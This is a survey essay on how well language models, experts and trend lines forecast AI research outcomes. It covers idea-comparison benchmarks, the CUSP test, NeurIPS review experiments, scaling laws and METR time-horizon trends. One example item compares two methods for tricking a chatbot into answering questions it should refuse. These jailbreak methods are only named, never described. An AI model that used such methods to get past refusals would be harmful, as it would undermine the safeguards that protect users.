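Surveys seldom cover which method will succeed, but since 2025 several research teams have directly tested how well language models or people can predict this. They hide the results of finished experiments and ask for predictions, so they can score thousands at once instead of waiting years for the answers. But the questions come from published work, so they leave out most of the failed ideas that nobody wrote up.

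### Two ideas from the same paper

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, the forecaster reads a research goal and descriptions of two ideas, then predicts which one performed better. One pair consists of two methods for tricking a chatbot into answering questions it should refuse. The winner is the method that did better on at least two of three benchmarks.

The researchers used a language model to build the pairs of ideas from papers at leading AI conferences. The model listed the methods compared in each paper's results tables and summarised each method without its results. Papers often describe rival methods briefly or unfairly, so the model summarised those from the original papers. Both ideas in a pair came from the same paper's experiments, because scores from different papers may reflect different settings. The researchers labelled the idea that won on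 more benchmarks as the better one and dropped ties. This left 6,000 pairs for training and 1,585 for testing. Sixteen students checked the test pairs against the papers, and the share of wrong labels they found fell from 11% in the first round of cross-checking to 2.5% in the fourth.

To build the forecasting system, the researchers trained a copy of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 further on the 6,000 pairs and added a program that looked up related papers. Every test pair included at least one idea that appeared after GPT-4.1's training data ended in June 2024, and the program returned only papers from before that date. The system picked the better idea in 77.0% of the test pairs. GPT-4.1 with the same program but without the extra training did so in about 52%.

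Language models are often biased towards whichever idea comes first, so the researchers asked every question twice, with the ideas in both orders, and gave credit only if the model chose the right idea both times. A model that guessed at random each time would therefore score 25% rather than 50%, and one that always picked the first idea would score zero. Without the search program, GPT-4.1 scored 42% on a sample of 600 pairs.

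The rule also means that a model can score near 50% and still have some knowledge of which ideas work. If a model contradicts itself on 35% of the pairs and is right on 80% of the rest, it scores 0.65 × 0.8, or 52%. Some of the improvement from training may therefore have come from answering more consistently rather than from judging ideas better.

### Experts on 45 pairs

The researchers also recruited 25 specialists in language processing, about two-thirds of whom had published on the topic they judged. The researchers selected 45 pairs that they describe as challenging. Five specialists judged each pair, taking about nine minutes each. The majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), and the trained system on 29 (64.4%).

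With only 45 pairs, the usual 95% margin for an accuracy near 50% is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 45), or about 15 percentage points either way. The experts' true accuracy on pairs like these could be anywhere from about 34% to 64%, and the system's from about 50% to 78%. If the two were equally skilled and made unrelated mistakes, a gap of seven pairs or more would still appear more than one time in ten. The margin on all 1,585 pairs is about 2 points, or somewhat more because some pairs share a paper, but the experts did not judge that larger set.

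The researchers then took the best-scoring expert on each topic, which raised the human result to 60.0%, and called this a ceiling. Choosing the best expert after seeing the scores inflates the result. If five people guessed on nine pairs by tossing coins, the best of them would get about 69% right on average, so the 60% is not evidence that any of these experts could do the task.

The experts also agreed little with one another. On average, each expert agreed with the majority 75.1% of the time. Five people answering by coin toss would agree with their own majority 69% of the time, because each person's answer counts toward the majority.

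Unlike these experts, a researcher choosing her next project can read for weeks, talk to people who have tried something similar, and run a small experiment first. The test measured quick judgements of written summaries, which is closer to what a grant panel member does with proposals.

### Spotting the paper's own method

Papers usually report that their own method won. Many pairs from a single paper will compare its new method with an older one, so a forecaster could score well just by recognising the new method. The answers are also based on what each paper reported, and published improvements often shrink when other people re-test them. A system that predicts the reported winner may therefore not predict which idea would win a fair comparison.

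The researchers looked for shortcuts of this kind. Accuracy was similar whether or not the newer idea in a pair had won, so the system was not simply choosing the newer one. It slightly favored longer descriptions. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas did not much reduce its accuracy.

They also had a language model suggest hundreds of other possible shortcuts and tested 289 of them. On average, the system was right 81.3% of the time when a shortcut pointed to the winner and 68.5% of the time when it did not. For 34 of the shortcuts, accuracy in the second case was below 62%. One of these was a preference for ideas tailored to a particular task. Accuracy was 80.6% when the winner was the more tailored idea and 62.0% otherwise. So the system does seem to rely on superficial features, but its accuracy is still well above chance when those features point to the wrong idea.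 The researchers acknowledge that it may rely on other irrelevant features they did not find.

Unpublished ideas offer a cleaner test because no paper's authors have selected the results. An earlier study collected 35 new ideas for prompting language models, about half from people and half from an AI system. Researchers carried them out, spending an average of 103 hours on each. After removing ties, the forecasting team had 33 pairs, each with a new idea and the baseline it was supposed to beat. The team's forecasting system correctly predicted the winner in 21 of them (63.6%).

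Someone tossing a coin would score at least 63.6% about one time in 12. Every pair set a new idea against a baseline, so a fixed rule might also have matched the system. For example, if 21 of the new ideas had lost, always choosing the baseline would have scored 63.6% too. The result is encouraging, but it would take a few hundred such pairs to show that the system can predict which untested ideas will work.

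### Pairs from public leaderboards

Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, built a larger set in a different way. They wanted an easy way to filter the hundreds of ideas that language models can now produce, many of which bring no measured improvement. Their evidence for this includes a 2025 study by Si, Hashimoto and Yang, which compared the ideas of language models and people after researchers had carried them out.

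Their 11,488 pairs came from Papers with Code, a website that ranked published methods on benchmarks. Each pair was two methods from the same ranking, often from different papers. The team sorted the pairs by the gap between their scores, measured in standard deviations of the scores on that benchmark. They trained Qwen3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on most of the pairs and tested it on 869. They used the same rule about order, so random guessing would again score 25%.

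| Test pairs | Trained 8-billion-parameter model | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Scores about 1 standard deviation apart (494 pairs) | 70.9% | 61.9% |
| About 2 apart (284 pairs) | 85.6% | 61.3% |
| About 3 apart (91 pairs) | 84.6% | 56.0% |
| All 869 pairs | 77.1% | 61.1% |
| Other fields, 2024 onwards (705 pairs) | 45.7% | 46.0% |

GPT-5, which had no training on the pairs, did no better when one method had won by a wide margin. Those pairs should be easier for a predictor that can judge ideas. The trained model did better on pairs with wider gaps, which suggests that it had learned something related to how well methods perform.

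However, the model may not have learned to forecast. Mule and colleagues split the ideas into training and test sets within each period, so the model trained on results from the same years as the ideas it was tested on. A forecaster in 2023 would not have the rest of that year's results. Newer methods also tend to win on a ranking that covers several years, partly because they start from stronger models. All but one of the trained models favoured newer ideas on the pairs with the widest gaps. One version that had to explain its answers sometimes wrote that an idea was better because it was "more recent", although the descriptions contained no dates.

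The last row of the table shows results from a harder and more realistic test. It covers fields such as speech synthesis and molecular chemistry, uses papers from 2024 onwards, and includes close contests. On this test, the trained model no longer beat GPT-5. Other versions of the model scored slightly higher, up to 49.1%.

Mule and colleagues also tested their models on the conference-paper pairs from the earlier study. The best scored 67.5%, which they compare with 51.4% for GPT-4.1 without extra training. A more demanding comparison is the 77.0% that GPT-4.1 scored after training on such pairs. Some of what a model learns evidently carries over to other collections, but a funder using such a filter in a new field should expect it to be less accurate there than in its published results.

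### Whether an advance will happen

In a test called CUSP, Wu and colleagues asked language models whether research ideas would reach a given goal and when, which a funder cannot learn from comparing two ideas. The test covers 4,760 advances between January 2024 and March 2026. The AI advances came from lists of popular papers and from benchmark rankings, and the others came from *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*. A language model wrote up to four kinds of task for each advance: a yes-or-no question, a choice among four methods, an open-ended request for a method, and a date to predict.

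One advance, from December 2025, was the finding that a new kind of compound strengthened the pain relief from morphine and fentanyl in mice without worsening fentanyl's effects on breathing and the heart. GPT-5.4 answered that nobody would show this by December 2025. It also chose the wrong mechanism from four options and predicted that the finding would come in November 2029, almost four years too late.

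For the yes-or-no task, Wu and colleagues made questions with the answer "no" by altering real claims, for instance by raising a required score or adding a condition. The next table shows how often each model answered "yes" to the real claims and to the altered ones.

| Model | "Yes" to real claims | "Yes" to altered claims |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 93.2% | 90.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.5% | 60.3% |
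| DeepSeek R1 | 46.7% | 50.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.6% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o | 19.0% | 23.4% |
| GPT-OSS | 17.6% | 22.4% |

Each model tended to give the same answer whether or not the claim was true. Four of the six answered "yes" slightly more often to the altered claims. The models were also overconfident. GPT-5.4's average confidence in its yes-or-no answers was 70%, but only half of them were right. On the multiple-choice questions, its confidence was close to its accuracy.

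The questions may cause some of the errors. An altered claim counts as false because the original paper's abstract does not support it, but it could still be true. One altered question specified that metal particles were smaller than two nanometres, though the abstract did not mention size. GPT-5.4 found the paper on the web and answered "yes". Wu and colleagues mark this as an error, but the finding may well hold for particles that small.

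With unrestricted web search, GPT-5.4 correctly answered 92% of the multiple-choice questions about advances after its training data ended, but only 55% of the yes-or-no questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 67% of the yes-or-no questions right. If a model does little better than chance even when it can read about what happened, its failure to predict the same answers is weak evidence that it lacks foresight.

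### Dating events that have already happened

CUSP scores a date by how many months *d* it is from the true one:

date score = e^(−0.1*d*)

An error of seven months scores about 0.50, and an error of two years scores 0.09. The score doesn't depend on direction, so a forecast seven months early scores the same as one seven months late. It also barely differs among very bad forecasts, since errors of four years and ten years both score almost zero.

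The hindsight rule, which always gave the average date of the events, beat all six models at predicting dates. Llama 3.3 came closest, scoring 0.500 against the rule's 0.578, although it was the worst of the six at choosing methods. Its answers clustered around the middle of 2025, near the middle of the period the events covered, so giving the same few dates probably explains much of its success.

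Testing only on advances that happened also makes dating them easier than real forecasting. Suppose a funder lists 100 possible advances, of which 30 will arrive at a steady rate over the next two years and 70 won't. Someone who knows nothing about them answers "one year from now" for all 100. On the 30 that arrive, no error exceeds 12 months, and the average score is about 0.58. The other 70 forecasts are badly wrong, but a test that collects its events afterwards leaves them out.

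This may help to explain why the models seemed better at dating AI advances. They averaged 0.46 or 0.48 on these (the paper gives both figures), compared with 0.29 or less in biology, chemistry, physics and medicine. They may understand the pace of AI research better, or they may expect everything in AI to happen soon, which would raise their scores because every event in the test did happen soon. When choosing the method behind an advance, they averaged about 53% for AI and 64% for biology, so the higher timing score doesn't reflect a better understanding of AI research in general.

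For advances after GPT-5.4's training data ended, letting it search background material from before that cutoff raised its date score only slightly, from 0.24 to 0.31. With unrestricted search, it scored 0.75.

Wu and colleagues have also begun to collect forecasts of events that have not happened yet, which avoids the selection problem. In April 2026, when the best score on OSWorld-Verified, a test of how well AI systems operate a computer, was 79.6%, they asked the models when the best score would reach 83%. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 83% in May, earlier than any of the models had predicted. They also asked what the best score without tools such as web search would be in October 2026 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. The answers ranged from 59% to 68%, up from 56.8% in April. A few dozen such forecasts, scored whether or not the event happens, would be better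 evidence about timing than thousands of questions about past events.

### People with the same evidence

Wu and colleagues also compared people with GPT-4o on 100 AI advances. Both used the same search results, all from before the cutoff.

| Task | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Whether it would happen | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| Which of four methods | 67.0% | 40.0% |
| Date score | 0.65 | 0.54 |

The people's date score is what a single forecast would get if it were off by about four months, and GPT-4o's is what one would get if it were off by about six. The participants answered after many of the events had happened. Wu and colleagues told them to skip any event they recognised, but they may have half-remembered some results without realising it. GPT-4o was also one of the weaker models. On all the AI multiple-choice questions in CUSP, without the packets, it scored 45.6% and GPT-5.4 scored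 81.7%, though many of those events happened before GPT-5.4's training data ended. So people's lead over GPT-4o doesn't show that they would beat the best models of 2026.

The people in this study did much better than the specialists who judged 45 pairs of ideas. They had evidence to read, and their yes-or-no questions may have contained clues, since a claim with an added condition or an unusually high threshold can look made up. They also predicted whether popular AI results would appear, whereas the specialists chose between two methods that both seemed good enough to publish.

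### Peer reviewers

Conference reviewers have an easier task than forecasters because they can see the finished experiments. If reviewers still can't agree on which papers are good, a panel is unlikely to reliably predict which proposals will succeed.

The NeurIPS conference has tested this twice by sending about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence ran the first experiment in 2014. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, report the second, from 2021, when the conference was more than five times as large. The 2021 committees did not know that anyone else was reviewing the same papers.

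| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Committees disagreed on acceptance | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Expected disagreement if they had chosen at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

Most papers were accepted by neither committee, which kept the overall disagreement rate down to 23%. Among the papers that one committee accepted in 2021, the other rejected about half. Some of these were close calls. Each committee's area chair recommended a decision and noted whether it could go the other way. When Beygelzimer and colleagues counted disagreements over such borderline papers as agreements, the overall rate fell to 16.0%. But on 24 papers, the two committees reached opposite decisions even though each was unanimous.

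Reviewers agreed least about the best work. One committee recommended 29 of the papers for a talk or other special attention and the other recommended 25, but only three papers were on both lists. Choosing at random would have produced about as much disagreement. This matters for a funder who can support only a few projects, because more selective choices depend more on who happens to be on the panel. Judgements about special attention also depend on how broadly interesting a paper is, which may be more a matter of taste than its quality is.

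Inconsistency between committees limits how well reviewers can predict a paper's success, but the limit is fairly high. The two committees' average scores had a correlation of 0.586 after discussion. If the committees' errors were unrelated to each other and to a paper's later success, one committee's scores could correlate with that success at no more than √0.586, or about 0.77, which would still be very good foresight. The experiments therefore show that a single committee's choices are noisy, but not how well its scores predict later success.

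Running a conference's reviews twice takes a lot of extra work, so *The Review Lottery* (2026) estimates the noise from ordinary reviews at ICLR, another leading machine learning conference, between 2017 and 2025. To check its method, it simulates pairs of committees and compares their disagreement with the NeurIPS results. With three reviewers per committee, the simulated disagreement matched the 2021 figure. A conference or funder might be able to measure the noise in its decisions this way, although matching one experiment is limited evidence that the method works.

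### Authors and their own papers

Authors know more about their papers than reviewers do, including which experiments failed. In 2021 the NeurIPS organisers asked authors to estimate the chance that each of their papers would be accepted. According to Beygelzimer and colleagues, the median estimate was about 70%, but about 26% of submissions were accepted.

If every author had said 70%, their Brier score would have been about 0.39, compared with 0.19 if they had all said 26%. An estimate of 70% was too high even for papers that one committee had accepted, since the other committee accepted only about half of those. Authors may have been overconfident about their work, or they may have judged it correctly and underestimated how much luck was involved.

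Authors were better at ranking their own papers. When an author had one paper accepted and another rejected, she had ranked the accepted one higher about two-thirds of the time. The decisions were so noisy that even an author who knew exactly how good her papers were would sometimes have appeared to be wrong. About a third of the time, co-authors disagreed about which of their joint papers was better. A funder might therefore learn more by asking a team to rank its own proposals than by asking how likely each is to succeed.

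### Citations and growing topics

Acceptance is an early and rather weak sign of success. *PRESCIENCE* (Ajith, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested predictions of what happens afterwards, using about 98,000 AI papers from October 2023 to September 2025. Unlike the leaderboard test, it followed chronological order, training its methods on the first year and testing them on the second.

One task was to predict how many citations a paper would receive in its first 12 months, given its title, abstract, authors and main references. An AI agent that spent up to 12 hours designing and testing prediction programs produced the best method. The method's ranking of the papers had a correlation of 0.53 with the true ranking. Its predicted citation counts had a correlation of only 0.44 with the true counts and were off by an average of 4.3 citations, when the average paper received fewer than six. A few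 papers receive far more citations than the rest, and their counts are the hardest to predict.

A simple method that used only the title and abstract ranked papers more accurately than one that used only figures such as past citations of the authors and of the works they built on (ranking correlations of 0.46 and 0.37). But abstracts usually include the experiments' results, which a funder reading a proposal would not have. Citations also measure attention, and researchers may cite a paper often because it offers a popular dataset or is easy to criticize.

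Another task was to predict a paper's content. Ajith and colleagues gave language models the earlier works a future paper would mainly build on and asked for its title and abstract. A second model graded how closely the answer matched the real paper, from 1 to 10. GPT-5 averaged 5.6, and an agent that could also search earlier papers averaged 5.9. Submitting one of the earlier works as the answer would have scored 4.3. The models therefore improved on what they were given, but knowing which works a future paper will build on is already a large part of predicting it.

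Ajith and colleagues came closest to testing predictions about whole research directions. They sorted the papers into 202 topics and tried to predict how much each topic's share of all papers would change from the first year to the second. They measured success by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than giving every topic the true average change. Extending each topic's recent trend in a straight line gave an R² of 0.15. The best method, which accounted for the influence of the authors working on each topic, reached 0.17. Both methods left more than four-fifths of the variation unexplained, even over a single year, although Ajith and colleagues tried only simple methods.

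A third method based its forecasts on how many citations each topic's earlier papers had received. Its predictions had the highest correlation with the actual changes, 0.61, but an R² of −2.37. It predicted fairly well which topics would grow relative to others, but its estimates of how much their shares would change were much worse than assuming the average change for every topic. A department could use such a ranking to decide which subjects to hire in, but could not rely on the estimates to decide how many people to hire in each. The forecasts also would not identify which topics were about to produce a payoff, because a topic can attract many papers for years before any of its methods works.

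## What scaling laws and progress trends can predict

Before training a large language model, developers can predict quite well how accurately it will guess the next word. They use scaling laws, which are formulas that relate a model's error to its size, data and compute, and which are fitted to many much smaller training runs. Forecasts of which research topics will grow are not yet very accurate.

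### Fitting a scaling law

To fit a scaling law, a developer trains many small models of different sizes on different amounts of text and records each one's final error. The text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model gives a probability *p* to the token that comes next, and the error is the average of −ln *p*. A model that always gave the right token a 10% chance would have an error of 2.3.

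A common formula is

error = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

where *N* is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) and *D* is the number of tokens. *E* is the error that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text, since no one can predict every next word. A computer searches for the five constants that best fit the small runs. The developer then puts in the size and the amount of text planned for the large run.

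Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted this formula to over 400 models at DeepMind. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found a mistake in the fit. They read 240 of the results off a published chart and obtained new constants:

error = 1.8172 + 482.01/*N*^0.3478 + 2085.43/*D*^0.3658

The table applies this formula to an invented small model and to two real ones from DeepMind.

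| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Size term | Data term | Predicted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 1 billion | 20 billion | 0.357 | 0.356 | 2.530 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.000 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |

Training compute is roughly 6 × *N* × *D* operations, so Chinchilla takes about 4,900 times as much as the small model. The typical probability assigned to the right token rises from about 8% for the small model to 14% for Chinchilla. Under this formula, the limit for any model is about 16%.

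### Right about the error, wrong about the budget

Gopher and Chinchilla used about the same amount of compute, but the formula gives Chinchilla, the smaller model, the lower error. DeepMind trained Chinchilla to test a correction to earlier advice from OpenAI. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on larger models. They had shown that error falls smoothly as models grow, with some trends spanning more than seven orders of magnitude. Each tenfold increase in compute cut the error by about 11%.

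Kaplan and colleagues advised developers with ten times the compute to make the model 5.5 times larger and use 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times. The gap widens as compute grows. With a thousand times the compute, the model would be 166 times larger and use 6 times as much text under the earlier rule, while both would grow 32 times under the later one. Developers had meanwhile built models of 175 billion to 530 billion parameters and trained nearly all of them on about 300 billion tokens.

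One cause of the discrepancy was how Kaplan and colleagues scheduled training. Developers gradually reduce how much each training step changes the model, and this works best if the reduction finishes when the training text runs out. Kaplan's team used the same schedule for every run, so results taken partway through made short training look worse than it needed to be. They also relied on smaller models, many with under 100 million parameters. Chinchilla, a quarter of Gopher's size, beat it on a wide range of tasks and scored 67.5% on MMLU, over 7 points higher than Gopher.

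A developer who followed the 2020 advice would therefore have been right to expect lower error from more compute, but would have wasted much of the money. The correction by Hoffmann and colleagues also contained a mistake. They had estimated how to divide compute between model size and training text in three ways, and the third put a key exponent between 0.454 and 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such a narrow range would require about 600,000 training runs. They found that the fitting program had stopped too early. Its constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, while the other two methods implied about 20, the ratio used to train Chinchilla.

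### A prediction made before the result

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a stricter test. Shortly after GPT-4 began training, the company predicted the model's final error on a collection of its own code, using only models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The prediction was very accurate.

Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI also recorded predictions of how often it would solve programming problems from the HumanEval benchmark. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were accurate for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest one. The method needed problems that even small models solved occasionally, so it could not cover problems that only a large model can solve, which matter most for forecasting new abilities.

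On another task, Hindsight Neglect, OpenAI's earlier models had done worse as they got bigger. GPT-4 reversed this trend, so anyone who had extended it would have wrongly predicted another decline. OpenAI did not publish GPT-4's size, data or compute, so outsiders can't repeat any of these calculations.

A scaling law does not give a date by itself, because it relates error to compute, not time. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute used for the most demanding models has grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, a ten-thousandfold increase takes 5.7 years, but at fourfold a year it takes 6.6. A forecaster who knows the scaling law perfectly can still be wrong by most of a year if they modestly misjudge budgets and chips.

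### Why test scores are harder

Few people outside a laboratory care about a model's next-token error, and scores on the tests they do care about are harder to predict. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced the problem for multiple-choice tests, using five families of models, in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*

To predict a model's score, a forecaster has to predict the probabilities it assigns to wrong answers as well as right ones. Suppose a small model assigns a probability of 2% to the right answer to a question and 1% to the most likely wrong answer, so it picks the right one. A larger model assigns 4% to the right answer, as the scaling law predicted, but 5% to the wrong one. The larger model gets the question wrong, even though it assigns twice the probability to the right answer.

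Schaeffer and colleagues tested how the scoring method affects the relationship between compute and performance on a set of school science questions. For about 90% of the questions, the probability that models assigned to the right answer had a correlation with compute above 0.75. The share fell to 40% when that probability was compared with the probabilities of the listed wrong answers. Marking each answer right or wrong weakened the relationship further.

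Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on 18 of them (39%). On the others, scores jumped suddenly, rose and fell, got worse or showed no clear trend. Small changes to the set-up also affected the trends. For example, a test of common sense had an irregular trend in one study and a clean one in another that worded the questions differently and used other models. The earlier study had found clearer trends when it averaged over dozens of tests, but this helps little when the payoff depends on the score on a single test.

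*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces a fixed formula with a neural network that learns how scores change, and reports predictions 44% better than a standard formula's across 66 tasks. Progress on hard reasoning tests, such as graduate-level science and olympiad programming, has surprised forecasters most, but *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) points out that earlier methods had not been tried on such tests.

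In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated how high a score developers can reach with a given amount of pre-training compute. They drew a line that about 98% of existing models fell below, then checked whether the same share of the next period's models did. On four of six tests, the share was within 2 percentage points of the target. On competition mathematics, new models exceeded the line more often than expected, especially in the second half of 2024. The periods were mostly three months long and the comparison covered only amounts of compute already in the data, so the result supports forecasts for the next quarter more than for the next few years. Knowing the compute reduced the average miss from 3.6 points to 2.2, a smaller improvement than one might expect.

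### What a cheap experiment can settle

Scaling laws can also help developers choose between methods, if they fit a law to each method and compare the curves. Researchers have often found that results from very small models are misleading. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue in *Small-Scale Experiments* that the main cause is poor tuning. They fitted laws to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters and tested the predictions on a model with 268 million. When they tried four combinations of training settings at each size, they saw no law. With 64 combinations a law appeared but extrapolated poorly, and with 256 it extrapolated accurately.

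The smallest models need the most tuning. Only 7.9% of settings came close to the best result at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million, but a 4-million-parameter model trains in under an hour on one graphics card. The team then applied its approach to the question of where to put the transformer's normalisation steps, which took the field years to settle, and got the answer that developers had eventually reached. However, the team knew that answer in advance, and it warns that small errors still build up when extrapolating the exact size of a gain.

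This kind of forecast is more useful to a funder than most, because it concerns a specific method. But the method must already exist and work in a small model.

### Doubling times that change

Forecasters usually predict dates by extending a trend over time. One of the most widely used trends comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on a range of computing tasks and gave the same tasks to AI models. They estimated each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes in half of its attempts. The horizon was about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, and the best models' horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

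The forecast depends heavily on which years and tasks go into the fit. METR also made the later fits for all years and since 2023, which the writer Dror Poleg reports on a site that charts METR's data up to April 2026. The last two estimates in the table come from METR (2026), which changed its set of tasks in January 2026.

| Data | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | About 7 months | 3.3 times |
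| All years, later fit | About 188 days | 3.8 times |
| Since 2023, later fit | About 129 days | 7.1 times |
| Since 2024, old tasks | 109 days | 10 times |
| Since 2024, new tasks | 89 days | 17 times |

Suppose the best model has a horizon of one hour today. A forecaster who assumes that horizons double every seven months expects 3.3 hours in a year. If they actually double every 89 days, the horizon will be 17 hours by then, about five times her forecast. She would have expected the horizon to reach 17 hours in 29 months, so her signed timing error is plus 17 months.

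The gap between the forecasts grows for more distant targets. Kwa and colleagues expected AI to handle many month-long software tasks within five years if the trend held and carried over to real work. If a month is 167 working hours and the projection starts from o3's release in April 2025, AI would reach month-long tasks in early 2029 with a doubling time of seven months, or in late 2026 with a doubling time of 89 days.

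Part of the faster rate comes from re-measurement. When METR changed the tasks, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Lowering the estimates for older models and raising them for newer ones makes the trend line steeper, even though the models are the same. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalyses METR's data and finds that how long a task takes humans is a good overall guide to how hard it is for AI, but that the relationship bends for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes. Progress through that range could therefore seem to speed up or slow down without any change in the pace of research.

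The older rate predicted progress over most of 2025 better than the newer one. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 a little over seven months after o3, and Sarma and colleagues report that METR put its horizon at nearly five hours. Starting from o3's 110 minutes, the seven-month rate predicts 3.8 hours and the 89-day rate predicts 10.3. This comparison uses only two models, and the later fit of 129 days suggests that the recent pace lies between the two rates.

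The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, also had to revise its rate. It shortened its doubling time for the length of cyber-security tasks that models can complete from 8 months to 4.7. Task length would grow 2.8 times in a year at the old rate and 5.9 times at the new one. If the new rate held, a one-year forecast made at the old rate would be a little under half the true figure.

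### The speed-up that came with reasoning models

Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, shows a similar break. Epoch AI estimates that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. Someone extrapolating the earlier rate in April 2024 would have expected a 15-point gain to take nearly two years, but it took about one. Epoch AI warns that its estimates for models from before 2023 are very uncertain, so the size of the change is uncertain too.

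The speed-up roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, using reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers. OpenAI released the first of them, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Epoch AI puts the index's growth since then at 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. The index sped up five months before o1-preview appeared, while Epoch AI dates a 40% acceleration in METR's series to October 2024.

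There is little sign that any published trend predicted these gains. METR first published its time-horizon trend in March 2025 and Epoch AI introduced its index later that year, so both organisations fitted their trends to data that already included the change. Epoch AI tested several curves by how well each predicted data left out of the fit. Two separate straight lines did best on three of the four measures, but a forecaster in early 2024 could have drawn only the first line.

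The scaling laws of 2020 and 2022 could not have predicted the gains either, because they describe pre-training and have no term for a later round of reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues note that their method would detect a new training recipe when new models score above the old line too often. This is useful, but it detects the recipe only after it has succeeded.

### How fast algorithms improve

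Estimates of algorithmic progress, the fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed performance, also vary widely, partly because they measure different things. Published estimates of the yearly reduction include about 3-fold, 6-fold and 16- to 60-fold. Over three years, a 3-fold yearly reduction compounds to 27-fold, a 6-fold reduction to 216-fold, and a 60-fold reduction to 216,000-fold.

The lowest estimate is for pre-training. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues, based on 231 language models, that the compute needed halves every 8.4 months. That is an efficiency gain of about 2.7 times a year, with an uncertainty range of 1.8 to 6.3 times. The same paper gives a similar rate for image recognition, where the compute needed halves every 9 months. Even for one kind of model, the rate depends on scale, since Gundlach and colleagues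 found much smaller gains in small models.

The higher figures are based on benchmark scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes one method, which selects models that matched an earlier model's capability with less compute than any previous model had needed. This method includes gains from better data and post-training, which a study of pre-training alone leaves out. It also tracks record-setting models, which improve faster than typical ones.

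It may also count copying as progress. If one company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations, and a year later another matches it with 10²⁴ by training partly on the first model's answers, the compute needed to match the old model has fallen tenfold. But the second company could not have done this before the first model existed, so the tenfold saving is weak evidence of how much less compute it now takes to build the next leading model. The higher rates are more relevant to a business waiting for today's abilities to become cheap. The lower rates are more relevant to a laboratory planning its next record attempt, though they still need to be used with care.

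### A steady line over changing methods

A trend in the best scores can continue while researchers replace the methods that produce it. Each point on the trend line is the best model's score at that time, so when one research direction slows, later points come from a more successful one.

In Epoch AI's figures, the best models gained 14 points a year on the index, while non-reasoning models gained 6. Non-reasoning models might have improved faster if developers had not moved people and compute to reasoning models, so nobody knows how much slower progress would have been without the change. But most of the recent growth came from reasoning models, a direction that the earlier trend gave no reason to prefer.

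A funder in the summer of 2024 could have extended the index's trend and expected another 8 points by the following summer. She would have been right that progress would continue, but would have underestimated the gain. Her forecast would have been the same whether she funded larger pre-training runs, reinforcement learning or alternatives to the transformer, so it could not have helped her divide her budget among them.

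## Can the timing of a breakthrough be estimated?

Trend lines have helped forecasters estimate roughly how fast the best scores will rise, but not which method will raise them. Some writers think nobody can predict when a discovery will happen. Others think fairly simple mathematics lets anyone assign a probability to each possible date, even for a problem they hardly understand. The dispute is older than machine learning, and many of its examples come from other fields.

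### Popper and the content of future knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper made the best-known case against prediction in his 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*. His targets were thinkers such as Marx, who claimed to have found laws by which one stage of history must follow another. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, sets out the argument in five steps:

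1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the course of history.
4. So there can be no theory of history comparable to theoretical physics.
5. So historicism, which needs such a theory, collapses.

Step 2 matters most for research forecasting. Popper supported it by remarking that "we cannot know today what we shall only know tomorrow". Anyone who could describe a future discovery in full would already have made it. For example, predicting the transformer in 2015 in enough detail to build one would have meant inventing it.

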